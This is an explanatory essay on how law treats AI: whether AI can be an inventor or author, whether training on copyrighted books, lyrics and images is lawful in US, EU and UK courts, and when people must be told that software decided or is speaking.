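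The guidance doesn't expressly deal with this situation. On a strict reading, nobody can validly patent the molecule, but in practice the chemist probably gets the patent, because the USPTO normally presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. If the patent turns out to be valuable, a competitor could later demand the chemist's chat logs in a lawsuit and use them to argue that the patent is invalid.

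A company that takes the strict reading seriously has a few alternatives. It can keep an invention secret, which may work for a factory process but not for a pill that any competitor can analyze. It can patent what its scientists added later, such as a new way of giving the drug to patients. American drug regulation also keeps generic copies of a new chemical drug off the market for several years, whether a person or an AI discovered it.

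In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in Thaler's case that a patent application could name him as the inventor and explain that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The ruling treats the person who prompted the machine as the inventor, even if the idea came from the machine.

### Do machines need an incentive?

One common reason for denying protection, which the D.C. Circuit partly relied on, is that copyrights and patents exist to encourage people to create, and machines don't need encouragement. In the *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* (2024), Thaler argued that if the Copyright Act was ambiguous, its purpose required protecting AI-generated works. The judges accepted that Thaler was worried about the people who build and use AI, but thought those people still had an incentive because they could claim copyright in works they made with an AI's help.

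The judges are right that a machine cannot be an author, but their answer about people depends on how easily people can claim works made with AI. If the Copyright Office is correct that prompts alone are never enough for authorship with today's systems, many users will have no copyright to claim.

The lack of copyright may not matter for AI-generated pictures. A novel might take two years to write and two minutes to copy, so without copyright the copier could undercut the writer. A picture that takes 30 seconds to generate hardly raises that problem. The AI company Hugging Face told the Copyright Office that the hope of owning copyright in a model's output drives "very little to no innovation in generative AI". The Office agreed that developers already have enough incentives.

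The argument is much weaker for patents. Suppose the AI finds the chemist's molecule for $10,000 of computing time, but testing it in patients costs $500 million. The AI can find the molecule without an incentive, but a company needs one to pay for the trials. If competitors could copy the drug as soon as regulators approved it, the company might never start the trials. That is a good reason to prefer something like the German approach.

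However, if AI makes such molecules easy to find, a company could try to patent thousands of them and develop only a few. Patent law already excludes inventions that would be obvious to a skilled person in the field. Abbott has argued that courts should eventually ask what would be obvious to the AI such a person uses. That test would exclude easy inventions directly, whereas the human-inventor rule blocks an AI's discovery whether or not it was obvious.

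### Does the rule protect human creators?

The Copyright Office also worries that AI-generated works will crowd out human ones. Universal Music Group told it that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threaten to dilute musicians' royalties. The Office argues that if copyright covered those tracks, even more would appear and fewer people could make a living from creative work.

Denying copyright to AI music helps human musicians in at least one way. Under American law, some streaming royalties for songwriting go into a common pool, and the Copyright Office has said that songs with no human author don't qualify for a share. But the lack of copyright makes AI music cheaper. A café owner can play an unprotected track without paying anyone, while a human songwriter expects a fee. One person who wrote to the Office predicted that American artists would be "swept away by a public domain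 flood" of cheap foreign AI content.

Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the buyer needs to own the work. A film studio that wants to sell toys of its main character has a strong reason to hire a human designer, because anyone could copy a character that an AI made alone. A restaurant that needs a picture for next week's menu doesn't care whether somebody copies it. The rule therefore most helps people who create characters, songs and stories that will be valuable for years. It does little for illustrators who do quick commercial jobs, many of whom may lose that work to AI first.

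### A reward for saying nothing

Thaler's side has also argued that the rule encourages people to hide their use of AI. Thaler disclosed that an AI had made his picture, and the Copyright Office refused to register it. Someone who submitted the same picture as their own painting would probably have received a certificate, because the Office handles about half a million applications a year and mostly relies on what applicants tell it.

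According to the government's brief, Allen's application named him as the sole author and didn't mention AI. The Copyright Office found out because the picture had been in the national news, and few pictures get that much attention. Patent applicants face a similar temptation to leave out AI's role, since an examiner will usually accept the name on the form.

Hiding the use of AI carries some risk. A court can disregard a copyright registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it, and a defendant in an infringement case has good reason to look for false statements. But most works never end up in court, so most people who hide their use of AI will probably never have to explain how they made their work.

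This is a drawback of the rule, but it doesn't mean that AI should be an author. Naming the user as the author would remove the temptation to hide the AI's role just as well, provided the user got the same rights as someone who had worked alone. A weaker right would leave some of the temptation. Under Britain's section 9(3), a 30-year-old illustrator who admits that a computer generated a picture gets 50 years of protection. If the illustrator claims to have drawn it and lives to 80, the copyright appears to last 120 years.

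## Is training an AI on books like a person reading them?

Training an AI on books is like a person reading them in one important way. Copyright protects an author's words but not the lessons a reader takes from them, so a person who learns to write thrillers by reading thrillers owes their authors nothing. But a computer, unlike a person, has to copy a book to process it.

AI companies train language models on enormous collections of text, including millions of books that they copied without asking anyone. When authors sue, it is usually the company that wants role substitution. Its argument goes roughly like this:

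1. Anyone may read a book, learn from it and write a new one without paying the author again.
2. Training is the same kind of activity. Software adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model gets better at predicting the next word. The weights end up holding mostly general patterns of language, not the text of the books.
3. The company has to copy the books to do this, but only because copying is how a computer reads.
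4. What matters is therefore the learning and not the copying, so training needs no license either.

The third step is the weak one. Copyright gives owners control over particular acts, such as copying a work or performing it in public, and reading isn't one of them. A reader therefore doesn't need a defense, but a company that copies a million books onto its servers does. Comparing the company to a reader may help show that the copying was harmless, but the company still made the copies.

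### Two judges and the schoolchildren

In the United States, the usual defense is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor favors "transformative" copying, which serves a different purpose from the original. The defendant has to prove fair use, and no single factor automatically decides the case.

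In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude models, and Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, that training on their books was fair use. The authors themselves had compared training to teaching a person to read and write, and argued that they should be able to forbid it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) reproduces Alsup's answer that authors can't stop anyone from learning from their works. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," Alsup wrote. People may have to pay to get a book, but not each time they read or remember it.

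The authors also feared competition from books written with Claude. Alsup compared this to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright law isn't concerned with that kind of competition.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria, Alsup's colleague on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called this an "inapt analogy". He was deciding *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors objected to Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. He wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. Legal Newsline quotes his view that no other use comes close to the same potential "to flood the market". He called this harm market dilution. It can happen even if the new books don't copy anyone's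 words, and even if nobody owns the copyright in them.

Meta still won because the authors who sued had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). Chhabria left open whether other authors could win with better evidence of lost sales, and he did not decide a claim that Meta had illegally shared books with others while downloading them.

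Both companies therefore won on training, and the judges disagreed about a harm that no one had properly tried to prove. Later cases may still depend on who was right.

If Meta had left one novelist out of a training set of a million books, Llama would have been just as good at writing novels and the novelist would have lost just as many sales, so copying that novelist's books did almost no harm. American courts partly avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. But the sales would still be lost to new books, and copyright has never protected a thriller writer from competing thrillers, so authors would have had no claim if Meta had hired 10,000 people to read novels and write new ones.

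Those 10,000 people wouldn't have needed to copy the novels, though, so no court would have asked about the effect on sales. Meta did copy them, so it needed a defense that depends partly on market harm. It seems wrong to ignore that harm just because people could have caused it lawfully. Chhabria seems right that dilution should count, though authors may find it hard to prove.

The U.S. Copyright Office had already rejected the comparison in a pre-publication report on training in May 2025. It pointed out that even human learning doesn't excuse all copying, since a student can't copy every book in the library to study. It added that people remember books imperfectly, filtered through their own personality and experience, whereas training uses perfect copies that a machine can analyze almost instantly, resulting in a model that can produce new works at superhuman speed and scale. Still, EconoTimes'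 *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that the Office thought some training might be fair use and some might not.

The point about perfect copies is less convincing than the point about scale. The copy of a novel in a training set is like the book on a student's desk, which is also a perfect copy. The finished model is like the student's imperfect memory, since most of what goes into a model doesn't come out word for word. Speed and scale are real differences, as they were with the price-watching software that Ohlhausen discussed.

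### Seven million pirated books

Anthropic had obtained books in two ways. One was to buy millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away. Alsup held that this was fair use too, because each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had paid for, as Sookman (2025) explains in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*.

Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*. It kept them in a permanent library for any use that might come up, and Alsup ruled that building this library was not fair use. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains how he distinguished the case from the Google Books litigation, in which courts had allowed Google to scan library books for a search tool. The libraries that worked with Google already had authorized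 copies, and all the scans served that lawful purpose. Anthropic started with no authorized copies, and it never used some of the books for training.

Alsup did not decide whether a company may download a pirated book if it uses the book only for training. Chhabria was more lenient with Meta, which had also used pirate sites, and treated its downloads as part of the training.

Anthropic settled before a jury could set damages. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that a judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Most of the seven million pirated files didn't qualify, often because they were duplicates or because nobody had registered the copyright in time. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not the models it has trained.

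Mills calls the sum a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had ruled the training lawful. Anthropic paid because of how it got the books. At $20 each, it could have bought all 480,000 for less than $10 million.

The comparison with a person works well for pirated books, because a person who filled a private library with seven million of them would also be liable, however much they had learned from them.

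### When the lyrics come back out

In Europe, where courts don't use the American fair use test, a 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owners opt out. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends.

EU courts can therefore decide many training cases without asking whether a machine is like a reader. Lawmakers wrote a separate rule for machines, and it is stricter than the rule for people in at least one respect, because a novelist can opt out of having a company mine a novel but can't stop other novelists from learning from it.

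GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over at least nine well-known songs. ChatGPT could reproduce their lyrics almost word for word, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*. In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. Some commentators took the ruling to mean that the mining exception never covers AI training. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets it more narrowly, as holding that the exception covers training but not memorization.

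Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, says a model has memorized a work if one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work from the model. Learning that many love songs rhyme "heart" with "apart" doesn't count as memorization.

The same Munich chamber applied its reasoning to melodies on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, GEMA gave Suno only the title, the lyrics and a style for each of six songs, repeating identical requests between 4 and 176 times, and Suno produced the original tunes. Lyrics influence where the stresses fall in a melody, but people can set the same words to completely different music, so the judges concluded that the tunes must have come from the model.

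Suno argued that its weights couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. The judges replied that GEMA had claimed only that the weights held these six songs. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which leaves out much of the original recording but is still a copy of the song.

If one request in 176 gets a model to reproduce a song, 100,000 such requests will produce about 570 copies, although it is reasonable to wonder whether a song that takes so many attempts to extract is really "in" the model.

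The judges also said that if current technology can't prevent memorization, the mining exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. That seems too broad. Memorizing six hits is a good reason to hold Suno liable for those six, but it isn't an obvious reason to prohibit training on thousands of songs that nobody can extract from the model. Suno would have lost anyway, because it had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading and so had no lawful access to the recordings. The judgment is not final.

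### A model in London

The photo agency Getty Images had less success in England against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that during the trial Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

That left a claim about the finished model. English law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work. Getty argued that the weights were one because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In November 2025, Judge Joanna Smith held that the weights were the product of patterns learned in training and weren't a copy of the photographs. The same reasoning would cover an artist who learned from pirated pictures abroad and then moved to London, since what the artist learned isn't a copy of the pictures.

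MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* warns that the Munich and London courts based their seemingly opposite rulings on different evidence. GEMA showed that the lyrics came out of the model, while Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights didn't store its photographs. The two courts might have agreed more if they had looked at the same model.

Getty has appealed on the meaning of "infringing copy", arguing that a model can be one even if it doesn't contain an actual copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of November 9, 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because of how a company made it, even if it had memorized nothing.

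### Memory and files

American law defines a copy as a material object in which someone has fixed a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it. Courts don't treat a brain as such an object, so a singer who knows 2,000 songs by heart doesn't possess copies of them. She may infringe copyright if she records one or performs it in public, but not by remembering it. A hard drive with the same songs on it does hold copies, even if nobody ever plays them.

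A model's weights are stored on a drive like any other file, but for most works they hold something closer to what a well-read person retains. Grimmelmann argues that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts applying current law to be more practical and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying. It would also be somewhat unstable, since a model could become a copy of a work when someone discovers an easier way to extract it.

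There are good reasons to treat a model that has memorized a song differently from a singer with perfect recall. If people's memories counted as copies, a copyright owner could object to what people know, which would be intolerable. A company can also put a model's weights on 10,000 servers in an afternoon, whereas nobody can duplicate a singer's brain and sell it. So it makes sense to call a song memorized by a model a copy, while treating training on the many books that left only faint traces like a person reading them.

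Even if a model contains a copy of a book, it matters whether users ever see that copy. Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of their books. Anthropic still won on training, partly because its filters kept infringing text from users and the authors didn't allege that any had reached users. In Munich, the copy in the weights would already be an infringement, though a filter might prevent a further one.

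### The appeals so far

Judges and their advisers mostly treat training as copying that needs an excuse, but they disagree about how easily to excuse it. None has accepted that learning is all that matters.

The first American appeals ruling on AI training went against the company that trained the AI. Ross Intelligence built a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the case involved 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that Ross's use of them was not fair.

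A lawyer who learned from Westlaw can go to work for a competitor. But a competitor that copied thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to build its product would be in legal trouble whether a person or a machine studied them, so this isn't a special rule for AI.

It is less clear how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, titled his article *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills describes the ruling as saying that training isn't fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Alsup had rejected the licensing argument, saying that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to a market for training licenses. The argument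 is also partly circular, because authors lose license fees only if companies needed a license.

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled in its first generative AI case, in which a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, said that the mining exception generally allows training. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the exception applies only if companies respect opt-outs and do not use obvious pirate sources or break through technical barriers.

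The judges don't have to follow this advice, and they may not address training at all. Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on such questions are provisional. If the court adopts his general rule, the Munich judges' broadest statement about memorization will be harder to defend.

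Szpunar was more concerned with what Gemini does when it looks up an article to answer a question. A person who has read the morning paper may tell everyone at work what happened. Szpunar would let a chatbot do much the same, because publishers don't own the news. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the chatbot could infringe the publisher's rights if it got around a paywall or repeated the article's wording so recognizably that the user no longer needed to read the original.

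## When must people be told that a machine decided or is speaking?

Someone who gets a rejection letter, or a message from "Sam in customer support", may not know that an AI was involved, and companies have no general duty to tell them. The duties that do exist mostly cover important decisions about people, such as those on loans and jobs, and conversations in which someone could mistake software for a human.

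Explaining a decision is a separate duty from disclosing that the other party is an AI. A bank can tell you exactly why it refused you a loan without mentioning that a model made the decision, and a chatbot can be labeled as an AI but give no reason for refusing your refund.

### American lenders owe reasons either way

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say the applicant missed a qualifying score. A true statement such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is specific enough.

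A lender must give specific and accurate reasons for a credit decision, whether a loan officer or a model made it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, confirmed in a guidance circular that this duty applies even when lenders rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) points out that a lender may therefore break the law by using a model too complex for it to explain.

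According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), a lender can't simply choose the closest match from the checklist of common reasons for refusing credit on the bureau's sample form. If a model rejects applicants because of their profession, for example, "income insufficient" probably isn't an adequate explanation.

The bureau withdrew the earlier guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau's position was that even lawful guidance should be withdrawn, and reissued only if necessary to reduce compliance burdens. That position has little to do with whether applicants deserve reasons. Lenders must still give reasons because the act and Regulation B require them, and applicants can sue to enforce that duty.

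The main reason a model rejected an applicant can depend on the method used to find it. Suppose a model gives Maria 40 points for her debts and 20 for her time in her job, and her total falls short of the pass mark. Applicants who only just pass average 55 and 40, so she scored 15 points below them on debts and 20 below on time in the job. By that comparison, her time in the job is the main reason. But all applicants together average 60 and 38, so she scored 20 points below them on debts and 18 below on time in the job, which makes her debts the main reason. Regulation B's official commentary accepts both methods. Maria's lender can list both factors, but a model might use 500, and the commentary discourages listing more than four reasons. The choice of method could then determine which reasons an applicant sees.

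Most other refusals in the United States need no reasons, so an employer or landlord can usually refuse without explanation. The circular's text in the Federal Register (2024) notes that a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers anyone, including employers and landlords, who acts against a person because of information in a consumer report. But the notice under that law mainly tells people where the report came from and how to dispute it.

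### Europe asks how much the machine did

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, distinguishes between decisions made by people and decisions made by software alone. Article 22 in principle forbids a company to use software alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person have a human step in, give their side and contest the result.

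Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about such decisions when collecting their data, and Article 15 lets people ask later. In each case, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

Because these rights depend on software deciding alone, a company might try to avoid them by having a human sign off on the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited one version of this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision.

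The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges worried that a different ruling would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

If a human analyst had sent the bank a recommendation, we would normally say that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice treats software's advice as a decision where it might not treat a person's advice as one. This seems justified when the recipient nearly always follows the advice and can't see the reasons for it, although a bank could rely on a respected analyst in the same way.

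The court explained what counts as meaningful information in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because software run by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor credit risk. The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the software had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could follow. A mathematical formula would not be enough. They suggested that a company could describe how much different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

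Under this approach, Maria might learn that she would have passed with €3,000 less debt. An American notice doesn't have to include this, and it can name a factor without explaining how it counted against her.

Two newer EU laws also cover decisions that software only influences. Under a 2023 directive on consumer credit, which EU countries had to apply from November 20, 2026, a lender that rejects someone must tell them if its assessment used automated processing. The applicant can then ask for an explanation and a human review. When a company relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the AI Act gives that person a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

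People applying for credit or jobs probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2, 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to that date. The postponed uses include credit scoring and employment screening, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

The European Commission also wants to loosen Article 22. In November 2025 it proposed clarifying that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could make it. Britain went further in February 2026, when it began letting companies automate most important decisions without meeting one of the GDPR's three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must still tell people about a decision and let them challenge it before a human, so Britain has relaxed its limits on automation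 much more than its notice rules.

### How much help from software counts?

California and Colorado will both start regulating automated decisions on January 1, 2027, but they set very different thresholds.

California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. Under the test quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), avoiding the rules requires a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, the state narrowed its definition after businesses complained that an earlier draft could cover spreadsheets and calculators.

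The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed references to artificial intelligence from the rules. One commenter feared that companies could then avoid the rules by claiming that their algorithms were "actually AI". The agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that does what the definition describes.

A California company covered by the state's rules on automated decision-making must notify people before it uses the software. It must describe how the software works and let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* lists exceptions to the opt-out, including some hiring and admissions tools that assess ability and don't unlawfully discriminate.

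Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies whenever software "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It applies even if a human makes the final decision, so an employer couldn't avoid giving notice by arguing, as Workday did in *Mobley*, that employers made all the decisions.

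A Colorado company can give the first notice by putting a prominent link near the application form. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to correct wrong data and how to ask for a human review, though it has to offer the review only where "commercially reasonable". The person can also ask for the software's name, version and developer.

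Colorado's draft rules, the Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), give the example of an employer that gives a software score the same weight as interviewers' scores. The employer would have to explain this to any candidate it rejected. In California, the employer would owe no such notice if a manager understood the software's score, considered it with everything else and could overrule it.

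The August draft would also require Colorado companies to give the main reasons for a refusal. Vague references to "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, much as under Regulation B for lenders. A landlord who doubled a tenant's deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score (for example, 82 out of 100) and the data behind it.

Colorado's attorney general published a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft still went beyond the statute, and asked for at least a year to comply. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a problem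 before the state sues.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date.

Australia's new disclosure duty, which starts on December 10, 2026, also covers software that only helps a human decide. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty applies when the software does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that could significantly affect someone. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) notes that this covers more decisions than the GDPR does. But companies only have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. Rejected applicants won't get a notice about their own case, and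 very few people read privacy policies, so the duty will probably help journalists and regulators more than applicants.

### One loan, refused three ways

Suppose Maria asks her bank for a personal loan of 10,000 dollars or euros, and the bank refuses. In the first version, a loan officer reads her credit report and decides. In the second, the officer also considers a credit score that an agency's software calculated. In the third, the bank's software uses the same score and refuses her within seconds.

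| Who refused? | What Maria learns in the United States | What Maria learns in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The main reasons, where the report came from and how to dispute it | That the bank refused, and what it found in any credit database it checked |
| Loan officer with a score | The same, plus her score | The same, plus that the bank used automated processing and how to get an explanation and a review |
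| Software alone | The same as with a score | The same as with a score, plus advance notice that software makes such decisions |

In the United States, Maria always learns why the bank refused her, but federal law doesn't require the bank to mention the software. From January, a Colorado bank will have to disclose the software too, which it can do with a brief statement in the federal notice. California's rules list lending as a covered decision, but the state's privacy law exempts most personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers data that California's rules exempt.

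In the EU, Maria learns least about why she was refused a loan when a human made the decision. EU law has no general requirement to give reasons for refusing a loan, so she may never find out if the officer refused her because of her handwriting.

In the second version, Maria's rights under the GDPR depend partly on how closely the officer follows the score. The *SCHUFA* ruling lets her ask the agency to explain its logic if the officer refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but probably not if the officer often overrules the score. She can't tell which is true without knowing how the officer treated other people. The new consumer credit directive partly solves this, since she can ask the bank for an explanation in either case.

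### People decide opaquely too

Disclosure rules that apply only when automation is used can produce odd results. Once Colorado's law takes effect, a landlord who rejects a tenant because of a software score will have to describe the software's role, but one who relies on a hunch generally won't have to explain anything, even though the hunch may well be a worse basis for the decision.

People can't contest a decision they don't understand. Maria can't correct an error about her debts if she doesn't know that her debts mattered, whether a machine or a loan officer misread her file. Supporters of special rules for machines often raise this problem. It is a good reason to explain important decisions, but not to explain only those that machines make.

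A second argument is about scale. As with driverless cars, every copy of a program may repeat the same mistake, and this supports extra duties for software. If hundreds of rejected tenants can find out that the same version of the same program scored them, a regulator can look for a pattern. Colorado's right to ask for the program's name and version helps with this, and it would make little sense if a loan officer had made the decision. Still, a written policy that every branch of a bank follows can do harm on the same scale without software.

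The usual objection is that human decisions are opaque too, so it is unfair to demand more from machines. There is good evidence that human decisions are opaque. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered.

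A loan officer may be just as wrong about why Maria seemed unreliable. The officer can also make up a respectable reason afterwards, and nobody can rerun the interview to check. A model is much easier to test. The bank can change only Maria's debts and see whether she passes, which is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian case. It is therefore often more reasonable to require explanations for software's decisions than for people's. But the objection is right that a rejected person needs reasons in both cases, and the American lending rule handles this best because a lender can't avoid it by adding or removing a human.

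Some people defend Article 22 on grounds of dignity instead, arguing that nobody should have their future settled by a calculation. A clerk who adds up points on a printed form treats Maria in much the same way, though. The dignity argument seems stronger as a reason to let her speak to someone than as a reason to tell her that software was involved. (It is a separate question whether the human who then reviews her case does any good.)

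### Chatbots that could pass for people

The EU has the broadest duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. It comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains that whoever supplies an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, must design it to tell people that it is an AI no later than their first interaction with it, unless this is obvious.

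The exception for obvious cases is shrinking. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted by text with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then guessed which was which. When the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to adopt a human-like persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. A button marked "AI assistant" can make it obvious that users are talking to an AI, but the conversation alone may no longer do so.

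Article 50 also covers AI-generated content that people encounter outside a conversation. Companies must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* notes that generators already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Anyone who publishes deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) must disclose that they are artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. But publishers don't have to label such text if a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. In effect, readers have someone to hold responsible, so it matters less whether AI wrote the first draft.

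American states mostly have narrower rules:

- Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. This requires intent, so a company that merely uses a convincing chatbot may not break the law.
- A newer California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The operator must reveal that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours. People whom a violation injures can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.
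- Businesses in Utah that use a chatbot to deal with consumers must generally disclose that it is an AI if someone clearly asks. In high-risk conversations, such as those with medical advice, licensed professions have to disclose it without being asked. Mental health chatbots must disclose it before the first use, whenever a user asks, and again after a week's break.

Starting January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require chatbot operators to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to the state Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

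If a call center worker named Sanjay introduces himself as Sam, few customers would feel cheated, because they are still talking to a person, as they expected. If Sam is software, a customer who thinks he is a person has made a bigger mistake. How much it matters depends on the conversation. A customer who only wanted to know the opening hours loses nothing if the answer is right, but someone who confides in a companion chatbot for months may have believed that another person cared about them, and accurate answers don't make up for that.

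Utah's general rule works well for customers who suspect they are dealing with software, because they only have to ask. But the people it should protect most are those who have been completely fooled, and they have no reason to ask.

### What people do when they know

Telling people that a speaker is an AI can greatly change their behavior. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either a human or an AI. When customers weren't told they were talking to an AI, it sold as much as the company's proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%.

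In a 2019 study by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 698 people played a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Players cooperated more often with software they thought was human than with real people. The software lost this advantage when players knew what it was, and they continued to distrust it even as it kept cooperating.

Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using an AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned an AI, even alongside a doctor. Companies that have to disclose AI assistance under Colorado's law may therefore lose some trust even when their staff check everything carefully.

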